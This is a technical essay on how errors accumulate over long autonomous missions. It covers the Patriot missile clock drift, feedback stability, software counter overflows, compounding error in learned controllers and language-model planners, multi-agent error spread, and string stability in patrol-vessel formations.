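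The computer counted time from start-up in whole tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the software multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as a third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers had room for only 24 bits. The stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. GAO lists how far this moved the range gate:

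| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The 55-metre shift after 8 hours was 20% of the gate. According to the Army's Patriot office, the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table are based on a Scud speed of about 2 kilometres a second, but the text of the same report gives a speed nearer 1.7. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still put the Scud far outside the gate.

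The clock error alone does not explain the shift. To predict the Scud's next position, the software needed only the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times were too small by one part in a million, the time between them would be too small by the same proportion, which would misplace a Scud by about 2 millimetres over one second.

Skeel found that programmers had earlier added a more accurate conversion routine to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated clock error in the result and made the partial improvement worse than none.

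Skeel's arithmetic is correct. Truncating 0.1 after 23 binary places makes it too small by exactly one part in 2²⁰, and 360,000 seconds divided by 2²⁰ is 0.3433 seconds, as in the table. His account of the missing routine is harder to check, because he attributes it only to "further inquiries". But it explains why the error grew with running time, which the truncation alone would not.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how many hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

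If the shift reaches 20% in 8 hours and the limit is 50%, the battery reaches the limit after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero, so restarting every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day. This would have let the battery track the missile, but it might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

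American commanders also had portable data recorders but chose not to connect them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Israelis recorded their batteries' performance, and the Army learned of the shift from that data.

### Unstable feedback and the predictability horizon

The Patriot's 20 hours were its predictability horizon, the time a growing error takes to exceed the mission's tolerance. For constant drift, the horizon is the tolerance divided by the drift rate. Unstable feedback requires a different formula because the error grows faster as it gets larger.

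Suppose a patrol vessel keeps its place in the line by changing speed by 0.1 metres a second for every metre of error, and holds the new speed until its next position fix. If it is one metre too far ahead and gets a fix every ten seconds, it slows by 0.1 metres a second and is back in place at the next fix. If jamming stretches the interval to 21 seconds, the vessel drops back 2.1 metres and ends up 1.1 metres behind its place. It then speeds up and ends up 1.21 metres ahead. The error grows by 10% with each fix and passes 10 metres in under nine minutes.

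The engine's limits would soon stop this growth. If the engine can change the vessel's speed by at most 1 metre a second, the vessel will keep swinging about 10 metres ahead of and behind its place, which wastes fuel but is unlikely to sink a vessel. An aircraft that overcorrected its roll in the same way might turn over before it reached such a limit.

While it lasts, the growth follows *x*(*t*) = *x*₀e^(*λt*). Setting *x*(*t*) equal to the tolerance Δ and solving for the time gives the horizon:

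*T* = ln(Δ/*x*₀)/*λ*

Small errors can also grow in this way without any fault in a controller. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied simple, non-random equations for fluid flow. He found that solutions which never repeat are ordinarily unstable, so two slightly different starting states can end up considerably different. A more accurate start then adds less time than one might hope, because the horizon formula contains a logarithm.

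Suppose an error doubles every 4 hours, so that *λ* = ln 2/4, and the tolerance is 500 metres. An initial error of 1 metre reaches the limit after about 36 hours. A sensor ten times as accurate, with an initial error of 0.1 metres, extends this only to about 49 hours. For the horizon to reach 72 hours, the initial error would have to be under 2 millimetres. Doubling the tolerance to a kilometre adds just 4 hours. Slowing the growth is much more effective, because if the error doubled every 8 hours, a 1-metre error would stay within 500 metres for nearly the whole patrol.

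These figures are illustrative, because working station-keeping damps errors instead of doubling them. Errors are more likely to grow this way when a vessel drifts without power in eddying water, where a small difference in starting position can put it in a different current.

An eight-hour trial can also give a badly wrong idea of how large an error will become on a longer mission. A 1-metre error that doubles every 4 hours reaches 2 metres halfway through the trial and 4 metres at the end. If the error instead grew at a constant rate to 4 metres, it would be 2.5 metres at the halfway point, and ordinary satellite navigation could not reliably detect that half-metre difference. By hour 72, constant drift would bring the error to 28 metres, while continued doubling would bring it to 262 kilometres. In practice, the doubling error would reach some physical limit or cause an accident long before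 then.

### When feedback stops the growth

With frequent position fixes, the same correction of 0.1 metres a second for each metre of error has the opposite effect. Let *k* be the correction rate, here 0.1 per second, and let *d* be the speed at which wind and current push the vessel out of place. The error then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *d* − *kx*

If *d* never exceeds *D* in either direction, the solution is bounded:

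|*x*(*t*)| ≤ |*x*₀|e^(−*kt*) + (*D*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*))

The initial error fades and the bound settles at *D*/*k*. With a drift of 0.5 metres a second, this is 0.5/0.1 = 5 metres. At that distance, the vessel corrects at 0.5 metres a second, which cancels the drift. A vessel that starts 50 metres out of place in the direction of the drift is about 5 metres out after a minute, and still is after 72 hours. Without correction, the same drift would carry it 130 kilometres in that time.

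If two vessels face the same drift but start with different errors, their errors also converge, because the gap between them shrinks as e^(−*kt*). Engineers call such a system contracting. The starting error soon makes almost no difference, which is the reverse of what Lorenz found. Contraction is also the best reason to trust a short trial, because if the trial established *D* and *k*, and neither changes later, the calculation doesn't depend on the length of the mission.

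The bound fails if the vessel cannot make the correction that the formula requires, which engineers call saturation. If the patrol vessels cruise at 10 knots and can reach 12, they have about 1 metre a second of spare speed. Against a current of 1.2 metres a second, the formula gives an error of 12 metres, but the vessel falls behind by 0.2 metres every second and is 500 metres out of place after 42 minutes. A trial in a current of 0.9 metres a second would not have revealed this problem.

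The bound fails less visibly when the vehicle loses position fixes, because the correction then acts on the estimated error instead of the true one. If the estimated position is wrong by *M*, the true error can be as large as *D*/*k* + *M*, and under dead reckoning *M* keeps growing. About two hours before the *Royal Majesty* grounded, its displays showed it within 200 metres of its planned track. The autopilot had an off-track alarm, which NTSB found set at 200 metres, but the alarm could not detect the error while the autopilot treated the receiver's wrong position as valid. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which used radio navigation signals that did not come from satellites. The investigators thought the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two positions and sounded an alarm when they differed.

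Later ships have had similar trouble. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* describes a passenger ferry whose electronic chart and one radar kept running on dead reckoning while alarms warned of a satellite receiver fault. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* describes a ship whose displayed position was 0.92 nautical miles too far west but looked normal until the receiver failed completely. A 5-metre bound around that displayed position would not have contained the ship, which was 1.7 kilometres away. The patrol therefore needs a second source of position, such as radar bearings on charted buoys, and a rule for what a vessel does when the two sources disagree.

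The bound can also fail if the real vessel does not respond as the equation assumes. If weed on the propeller halves the correction rate, the settled error doubles to 10 metres, which is harmless. An unmodelled delay is more dangerous, because with fixes 21 seconds apart, the rule that held the vessel within 5 metres makes its error grow. A trial with a clean hull and an uncrowded radio channel would miss both problems, so the assessor needs to measure *k* and the delay again late in a long run. A controller that has learned its behaviour from data may have no single *k* to measure.

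### Faults that appear only after long running

Some software faults cause no error until a counter or timer reaches its limit, so there is no growth to measure. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an order about one such fault in the generator controllers of the Boeing 787 airliner (Federal Register, 2015). After 248 days of continuous power, a counter in each controller overflowed (exceeded the largest number it could hold), and the controller went into failsafe mode. If a crew had powered up all four main controllers at the same time, all four would enter failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

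The order does not give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second would fill in 248 days. Laboratory testing revealed the fault. The FAA first required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that requirement with one to install new software.

The 787 had other faults of this kind with shorter limits. The FAA acted on a report that all three of the plane's flight control modules might reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the function that checks the age of messages on the plane's data network could stop working after 51 days, possibly without warning. A patrol vessel with this fault might steer by a neighbour's old position as if it were new. The clock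 problem at hour 60 has the opposite effect, because vessels discard fresh reports as old.

The example closest in duration to a patrol is a fault in the Airbus A350. *Airworthiness Directive* (2018), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes a fault that could cut avionics off from the aircraft's data network after 149 hours of continuous power. The effects ranged from losing a backup to losing a function completely. The fault was found in service, and airlines had to restart the aircraft's systems at least every 149 hours until new software was available.

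The timer's 149 hours start when the crew switches the power on, which may be days before the vessels sail. A vessel that had already spent more than 77 hours running in harbour would reach the limit during a 72-hour patrol. If the crew had switched on all 100 vessels together, they would all reach it at the same time.

The horizon formula does not help with these faults, because the error is zero until a counter overflows. Testers can instead set each counter they know about close to its maximum before a trial, so that any overflow happens within minutes. To catch overflows in the other counters, they have to leave some vessels switched on for longer than the mission and its preparation combined.

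## Estimating how learned controllers and language-model planners fail over long tasks

The 5-metre bound on a vessel's position error depends on a measurable correction rate, which software that has learned to steer from examples may not have. Engineers build this software through imitation learning, in which they record what skilled people do and train a program, usually a neural network, to respond to similar situations with similar actions.

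Suppose a patrol vessel's steering software learns from recordings of experienced helmsmen. Good helmsmen rarely stray far from the planned track, so the recordings might contain thousands of hours within 50 metres of it and almost nothing from 300 metres away. The software steers slightly less well than they do, and eventually a gust and a clumsy correction leave the vessel 80 metres off track. The recordings contain few examples at that distance, so the software's next action is more likely to be wrong and may carry the vessel to where there are even fewer. Testing the software on more recordings of helmsmen would not reveal the problem, because the helmsmen stay close to the track in those too.

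### How the cost of a mistake grows with task length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Divide the task into *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 (on track) and 1 (astray). Let *ε* be the software's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert's, in situations that the expert encounters. Until its first mistake the software has done what the expert would have done, so *ε* applies. After that it may face situations without examples, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step *t* then adds at most *T* − *t* + 1. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

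*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

If mistakes are more likely early in the task, the sum can reach *T*²*ε*, which is Ross and Bagnell's bound.

Suppose the steering software makes one decision a minute and differs from the helmsman once in 100,000 decisions. On an eight-hour trial (480 decisions), the vessel would be astray for at most 1.2 minutes on average. On a 72-hour patrol (4,320 decisions), it would be astray for at most 93 minutes on average, about 81 times as long for a mission nine times as long. About 96 patrols in 100 would pass without a mistake, but in the other four the vessel could be astray for a day and a half.

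Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks do incur a cost that grows this way. In many tasks, the extra cost grows more slowly. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *uTε*, which grows only in proportion to *T* if *u* stays fixed. If a helmsman could always bring the vessel back within five minutes, *u* would be about 5, and the patrol's extra cost would fall from 93 minutes to about 13 seconds. But *ε* here is the error rate in situations that the software itself reaches, and recordings of helmsmen don't provide that rate.

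### Training on the learner's own mistakes

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), Ross and colleagues' method, supplies the missing examples. Engineers train a controller on the expert's recordings, let it run, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these answers to the existing examples, train a new controller on all of them, and repeat. Finally, they keep the controller that performs best in validation. On the patrol, a helmsman would have to say how to recover from 80 metres off the track, then from whatever unfamiliar position the next version reached.

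With enough rounds, the method guarantees a controller whose extra cost is at most about *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error of the best available controller on the situations collected. If no network of the chosen size can reproduce the helmsmen's recoveries, *ε* stays large however long the training lasts. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to *uT*, and faster if each round includes only a few runs. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no damage. For a patrol vessel, most of the rounds would have to take place in a simulator, so the controller would learn to recover from simulated waves, which may differ from real ones.

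Plain imitation can also do better than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses training that penalises a controller by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, instead of counting mismatches. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the difference between the learner's complete runs and the expert's is at most 2 ln(*m*/*δ*)/*n*, where *m* is the number of candidate controllers, *n* is the number of recorded runs and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million candidates, 1,000 runs and *δ* = 1%, the bound is 0.037 whether the task has ten steps or 10,000. However, each recording must cover the whole task, and 1,000 recordings of 72 hours are much harder to obtain than 1,000 of eight hours.

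### Rudder angles and other continuous actions

That result depends on being able to match the expert's action exactly, which is realistic for choices such as "left" or "right". A rudder angle can take any value in a range, and a learned angle will nearly always be slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small errors can grow exponentially even in systems that seem safe. They constructed a family of systems that settle down after a disturbance, both when left alone and under the expert's control. Some member of the family then defeats any simple learned controller, with an error in use of at least

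*C* × min(1.05^*H* × *ε*, cap)

where *H* is the number of steps, *ε* is the scale of the error achievable on the expert's own data, and *C* is a constant. The cap depends on how abruptly the controller may change its response. Growth of 5% a step multiplies an error by about 130 in 100 steps and by a million in 283.

A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose an error *x* becomes either 1.1*x* or −1.1*x* at the next step, depending on which of two systems the controller is running, and the recordings look the same for both. A controller that adds a correction *kx* multiplies the error by *k* + 1.1 in one system and *k* − 1.1 in the other. For any *k*, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.1 or more, so the error grows in that system. In the full proof, both systems would settle if the controller did nothing, but copying the expert makes one of them unstable.

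The theorem assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions and gets no further practice or advice after the recordings end. "Simple" controllers respond smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness in their actions is the same in every state. The theorem describes the worst case, so 5% a step is not a forecast for patrol vessels. For systems that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues found a family of cases in which the error doubles at each step, whatever kind of controller the learner uses. They also proved that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states.

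Their simulation of one of the difficult systems showed that test scores can be misleading. As training went on, the controller's error on held-back recordings fell while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than every controller that had learned from the expert.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two common practices can prevent this growth. One is to disturb the controls while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include recoveries. In simulated robot tests, this worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The other, action chunking, has the controller choose several actions at once and carry them out before using new measurements. This reduces how often bad feedback can enlarge an error, but it works only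 if the system is stable without feedback.

If the learned software chooses only headings, an autopilot that holds them can provide the stability. But a vessel following a ten-minute chunk at 10 knots would travel 3 kilometres without responding to anything new, which is unacceptable in a ferry lane. Disturbing the helmsmen's controls is the better remedy for the patrol.

### Counting the decisions of a language-model planner

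A swarm might also use a language model to plan for the whole group. Suppose one planner reviews the patrol every five minutes and decides which vessels should move, making 864 decisions in 72 hours. If each decision has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of no error is (1 − *p*)^864. A planner that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 42% chance of finishing without an error, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has about a 92% chance. A 99% chance would require an error rate of no more than about one in 86,000 decisions.

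The calculation treats every error as final, but the planner may correct many of them five minutes later. If a separate check caught nine errors in ten before they did harm, a 99.9% reliable planner would have the same 92% chance as a 99.99% reliable one. The check must fail for different reasons from the planner, though, because a second copy of the same model might repeat its mistakes.

Errors that make later errors more likely have the opposite effect. A planner that wrongly records vessel 40 as sunk may spend the next hour moving vessels to fill a gap that does not exist. Suppose the first error raises the chance of a wrong decision from 0.1% to 10% for the rest of the patrol. The chance of completing the patrol without an error is still 42%, because the error rate doesn't change until the first error. But the expected number of wrong decisions rises from 0.9 to about 29. An assessor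 who measured only how often missions were free of errors could not distinguish this planner from one whose error rate stayed at 0.1%.

### Testing constant risk against METR's time horizons

Measurements of long tasks can show whether the risk of failure stays constant. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, gives agents (language models that can use tools and act over many steps) more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

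If the risk of failure were constant per hour of task length, the chance of success on a task of length *t* would be 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. Success would then be 80% at a task length of (ln 0.8/ln 0.5)*h*, or about 0.32*h*. In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Constant risk would imply an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours, but METR's estimate was about 3.1 hours. Since 16 hours is a lower bound, the true gap may be wider.

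The comparison is evidence against constant risk, but weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to success against the logarithm of human task time. Constant risk would produce a curve of a different shape, so some of the gap comes from METR's choice of curve.

Better evidence comes from how failures cluster. METR runs each task six times. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. If it had an even chance on each of those tasks, it would succeed all six times on only about one in 64. Much of the risk therefore depends on which task the model gets. A patrol planner with 99.9% average reliability might likewise fail every time in one rare situation, such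 as two ferries crossing the line together. If that situation lasted an hour, the planner could make 12 wrong decisions in a row.

The choice of curve matters most for long tasks, where METR has the least data. A logistic curve through the two Mythos figures gives a 22% chance of success on a 72-hour task, while assuming a constant risk of failure with the same 50% horizon gives 4%. Neither figure is a forecast for the patrol, because METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the software runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

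METR's tasks also differ from a patrol. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a clear goal that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to vary between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Each run starts afresh, so an error in one task cannot affect the next, whereas a wrong entry in the planner's notes at hour 5 of a patrol may still be there at hour 60.

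It is also unclear how long a task the patrol is. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If the planner could make each decision from the current positions alone, the patrol would be a five-minute task done 864 times. It becomes one long task to the extent that decisions depend on earlier events, such as a vessel reporting a weak engine the day before. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A swarm that can fail at most one mission in 1,000 needs evidence at a reliability level much higher than 99%.

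### Do teams of agents correct errors or multiply them?

A patrol could instead give each vessel its own planner. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single language-model agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six task sets included web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same limit on the total text they could read and write.

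| Arrangement | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, results joined at the end | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues define the factor in the last column as a measure of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, and they estimate it from the text the agents produce. A factor of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often, since one agent already fails more than half its tasks. They put the ratio of actual failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what the averages in the table imply. In their statistical model, the factor had no significant effect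 of its own on success.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers *n* agents that each do a separate part of a job and fail independently with probability *p*. If any one error spoils the result, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *np*, so the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches a fraction *d* of the errors, this limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*). The paper presents the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside this bound, but they measure something else. The bound also does not hold if one agent's error makes another's more likely.

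The effect of using several agents instead of one varied widely around the average, depending on the type of task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a coordinated team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, one agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, a coordinated team 28.2% and independent agents 17.0%. The teams used much of their budget on messages about work that one agent could do in a few steps. Searching separate areas of sea resembles the financial task, while moving vessels one after another through a narrow channel resembles the Minecraft task.

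Coordination caught some errors but introduced others. Agents working alone overlooked something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. But misread messages and conflicting assignments, which independent agents cannot have, occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 12.4% when agents also messaged each other. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and none of the tasks involved physical vehicles or long missions. Two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks for each combination. The results can help engineers choose what to test on a swarm of 100, but they can't be used to calculate its failure rate.

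*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a false claim spreads once agents do exchange messages. In each round, an error passes across a link at rate *β*, and an agent that holds it drops it at rate *δ*. A small error grows at first if

*βρ* > *δ*

where *ρ*, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, measures how well connected the group is. For 100 agents, *ρ* is 99 if everyone hears everyone, about 10 if all communicate through one hub, and just under 2 if they form a line. If agents drop 10% of their errors each round, an error starts to spread when *β* exceeds about one in 1,000 in the first group, one in 100 in the second and one in 20 in the third.

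In the paper's experiments, errors quickly saturated groups with a hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. A tester therefore has to measure how often an error crosses each link, as well as count the links. The result is consistent with the benefit that Kim and colleagues found in having a coordinator, because a hub can catch a worker's error before it spreads, but an error in the hub's own instructions reaches everyone.

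### Language models in military swarms

Public information about language models in military swarms comes mainly from one American contest. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced the Orchestrator Prize Challenge, which seeks software that lets commanders direct fleets of autonomous vehicles in plain language. The contest offers up to $100 million and covers drones from different makers on land, at sea and in the air, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). NextGenDefense reported that the software must accept spoken or written orders and combine data from the whole fleet in real time.

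SpaceX and xAI are participants in the Pentagon's six-month drone swarm contest, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. Anthropic submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google's submission was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

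Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) gives the most specific account of a model's role. Two unnamed people said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ (2026) reported that several people familiar with the contest considered it critical to limit generative AI to translation, with people kept in the loop. Both reports describe intentions, and neither gives an error rate.

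Software that translates the crew's orders has far fewer chances to go wrong than a planner that makes a decision every five minutes. If the crew gave 30 orders in 72 hours and the software translated each correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of no mistranslation would be about 97%, compared with the planner's 42% chance of making no error. But each order may go to the whole swarm. If the software turned "stay north of the shoal" into "stay south of the shoal", all 100 vessels would follow the wrong order until somebody noticed.

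## Calculating how a disturbance grows from one vehicle to the next

Errors can also spread through the swarm when every command is correct, because each vessel reacts to its neighbours' movements. Suppose the patrol's leader swings 1 metre ahead of and behind its planned position, and each follower swings 5% farther than the vessel ahead of it. After 99 links, the last vessel swings by 1.05⁹⁹ metres, or about 125 metres. If each follower instead swung 5% less than the vessel ahead, the last one would swing by 0.95⁹⁹ metres, or about 6 millimetres. A line has string stability if disturbances shrink as they pass along it.

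The difference is easy to miss in a small trial. Eight vessels have only seven links, so at a ratio of 1.05 a 1-metre swing by the first vessel grows to 1.4 metres at the last, and ordinary waves would hide the extra 40 centimetres. For the last of 100 vessels to swing by less than 2 metres, the ratio must stay below 2^(1/99), or about 1.007. Testers would have to measure the ratio to better than 1% for both slow and fast swings, because it depends on the frequency.

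They would also have to disturb both ends of the line. Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017), in *Network Systems and String Stability*, simulated vehicles that react to the ones ahead and behind. As they made the line longer, pushing the last vehicle had a growing effect on the first, but pushing the first did not have a growing effect on the last. Unlike the overcorrecting vessel, whose error grew with every position fix, a string-unstable line can still settle after each push, but its largest swing gets bigger with every vehicle that joins.

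### Why a fixed distance from the vessel ahead fails

Under the simplest rule, each vessel measures its distance from the vessel ahead and adjusts its speed to keep that distance at 500 metres. When the leader speeds up and the follower reacts late, the gap widens, and the follower must go faster than the leader for a while to close it. The next vessel then has to catch up with a vessel that is moving even faster than the leader.

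Better tuning cannot solve this. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, considered identical vehicles that all use the same linear controller and measure only the gap ahead. Let |*T*(*ω*)| be the ratio of one gap's error to the error of the gap ahead of it, for a disturbance of frequency *ω*. If the controller is stable, the ratio satisfies

∫₀^∞ (ln|*T*(*ω*)|/*ω*²) d*ω* ≥ 0

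No vehicle can follow very fast swings, so at high frequencies the ratio is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. The integral can therefore be zero only if the ratio is above 1 at some lower frequency. Tuning the controller changes which swings grow and how fast, but it cannot stop all of them from growing.

In Seiler and colleagues' worked example, the ratio peaked at 1.21 for swings about seven seconds long. Over 99 links, that would multiply a disturbance by about 160 million. In practice, the rear vehicles would reach their engine limits or collide long before the disturbance grew that large. With only six cars, the largest spacing errors already occurred at the back.

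According to *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018), string stability is also impossible if each vehicle uses its distances from a few vehicles directly ahead. If each vessel instead reacts equally to the vessels ahead and behind, the controllers act like springs between neighbours, and small errors add up towards the front of the line. Suppose each of the 99 followers has just enough excess thrust to compress one spring by a metre. The last gap shrinks by a metre because its spring holds back only one vessel, but the first shrinks by 99 metres because its spring holds back all 99. The patrol could tolerate that at 500 metres' spacing but not if it had closed up to 50 metres to pass through a channel. Seiler and colleagues proved that the worst error in such a line grows without limit as vehicles join, if the controllers don't accumulate past errors.

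### What a leader's broadcast or time-based spacing changes

One remedy is to have the leader broadcast its position to every vessel. Each follower then corrects two errors, its distance from the vessel ahead and its distance from its proper place behind the leader. When Seiler and colleagues gave the two corrections equal weight in their example, the peak ratio fell from 1.21 to 0.605, so every disturbance shrank. A vessel that followed only the leader would not pass on disturbances from the vessel ahead, but it also would not react if that vessel broke down.

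The broadcast makes the whole line dependent on one radio signal. If jamming blocks it, each vessel goes back to following only the one ahead, and some swings grow again. The leader's position error would also reach all 99 followers at once.

Time-based spacing needs no broadcast. The target gap becomes *s* + *hv*, where *s* is a fixed distance, *v* is the follower's speed and *h* is the time headway. After the leader speeds up, each follower is allowed a wider gap, so it doesn't have to overshoot to close the old one. Klinge and Middleton, in *Time Headway Requirements for String Stability of Homogeneous Linear Unidirectionally Connected Systems*, showed that headway divides the ratio by √(1 + *h*²*ω*²). For the ratio to stay at or below 1 at every frequency, the headway must be at least

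*h*₀ = √(max over *ω* of (|*T*(*ω*)|² − 1)/*ω*²)

With a headway shorter than *h*₀, the worst error still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. In Klinge and Middleton's two examples, *h*₀ was 1.41 and 1.47 seconds. Applied to Seiler and colleagues' controller, the formula also gives 1.41 seconds.

Boats need more headway because they respond slowly. At very low frequencies the formula becomes √(2/*k*), where *k* is the acceleration that the controller orders for each metre of error. If a patrol vessel's controller orders 0.01 m/s² per metre of error, the headway must be at least √200, or about 14 seconds, which is 73 metres at 10 knots. The vessels could still sail 500 metres apart at that speed, with 427 metres fixed and 73 metres dependent on speed. Widening the fixed part gives each follower more room but leaves the ratio unchanged.

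Late information further increases the headway the vehicles need. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) proves that when followers set their spacing from delayed data, the line is string stable if and only if the headway is at least twice the delay. If position reports arrive ten seconds late, the patrol needs at least 20 seconds of headway, or 103 metres at 10 knots.

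Both kinds of spacing make successive vessels change speed at different places, which is awkward if they all have to slow down for the same bend. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) describes an alternative, in which each vehicle repeats the movements of the vehicle ahead after a fixed delay. With a delay of 97 seconds, the patrol vessels would be 500 metres apart at 10 knots, and each would slow down where the one ahead did.

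### Formations that wander as a whole

A string-stable line can still lose its shape. Suppose the patrol's line becomes 99 metres too long, with the excess spread evenly over its 99 gaps. Each gap is then only a metre too wide, so each vessel makes a tiny correction, and the stretch takes a long time to disappear. Meanwhile, wind and waves keep adding new errors.

*Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2011) calculates how far vehicles stray from their places, relative to the formation's average, when each vehicle is pushed at random and reacts only to nearby vehicles. The table shows how the variance (the average squared error) grows with the number of vehicles, *M*.

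| Formation | Vehicles know only their position and speed relative to neighbours | Vehicles also know their own speed, or drag slows them | Vehicles know their own position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | *M*³ | *M* | no growth |
| Flat grid | *M* | log *M* | no growth |
| Three-dimensional grid | *M*^(1/3) | no growth | no growth |

Increasing a line from 10 vehicles to 100 makes the variance 1,000 times larger in the first column and 10 times larger in the second. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows about 32-fold in the first column and threefold in the second. Errors grow more slowly in grids because many routes connect any two distant vehicles, and errors along different routes partly cancel.

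Because water causes drag on the patrol vessels, the second column applies when jamming removes satellite positions. The growth in that column is easy to check for a line. If each of the 99 gaps has an independent error of typically 20 metres, the distance between the first and last vessels has a typical error of 20√99, or 199 metres. An operator who checked each gap separately would find nothing unusual, even though the last vessel might be in a ferry lane. With satellite positions, the third column applies, and the error does not grow as vessels are added.

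In a simulation of 100 vehicles, Bamieh and colleagues saw the whole line slowly stretch and shrink like an accordion while the gaps between neighbours stayed fairly steady. When they disturbed only the first vehicle, the disturbance did not grow along the line, so string instability was not the cause. They proved that no local linear controller with limited control effort can improve on these growth rates, assuming the vehicles are identical and respond in the same way to neighbours on either side.

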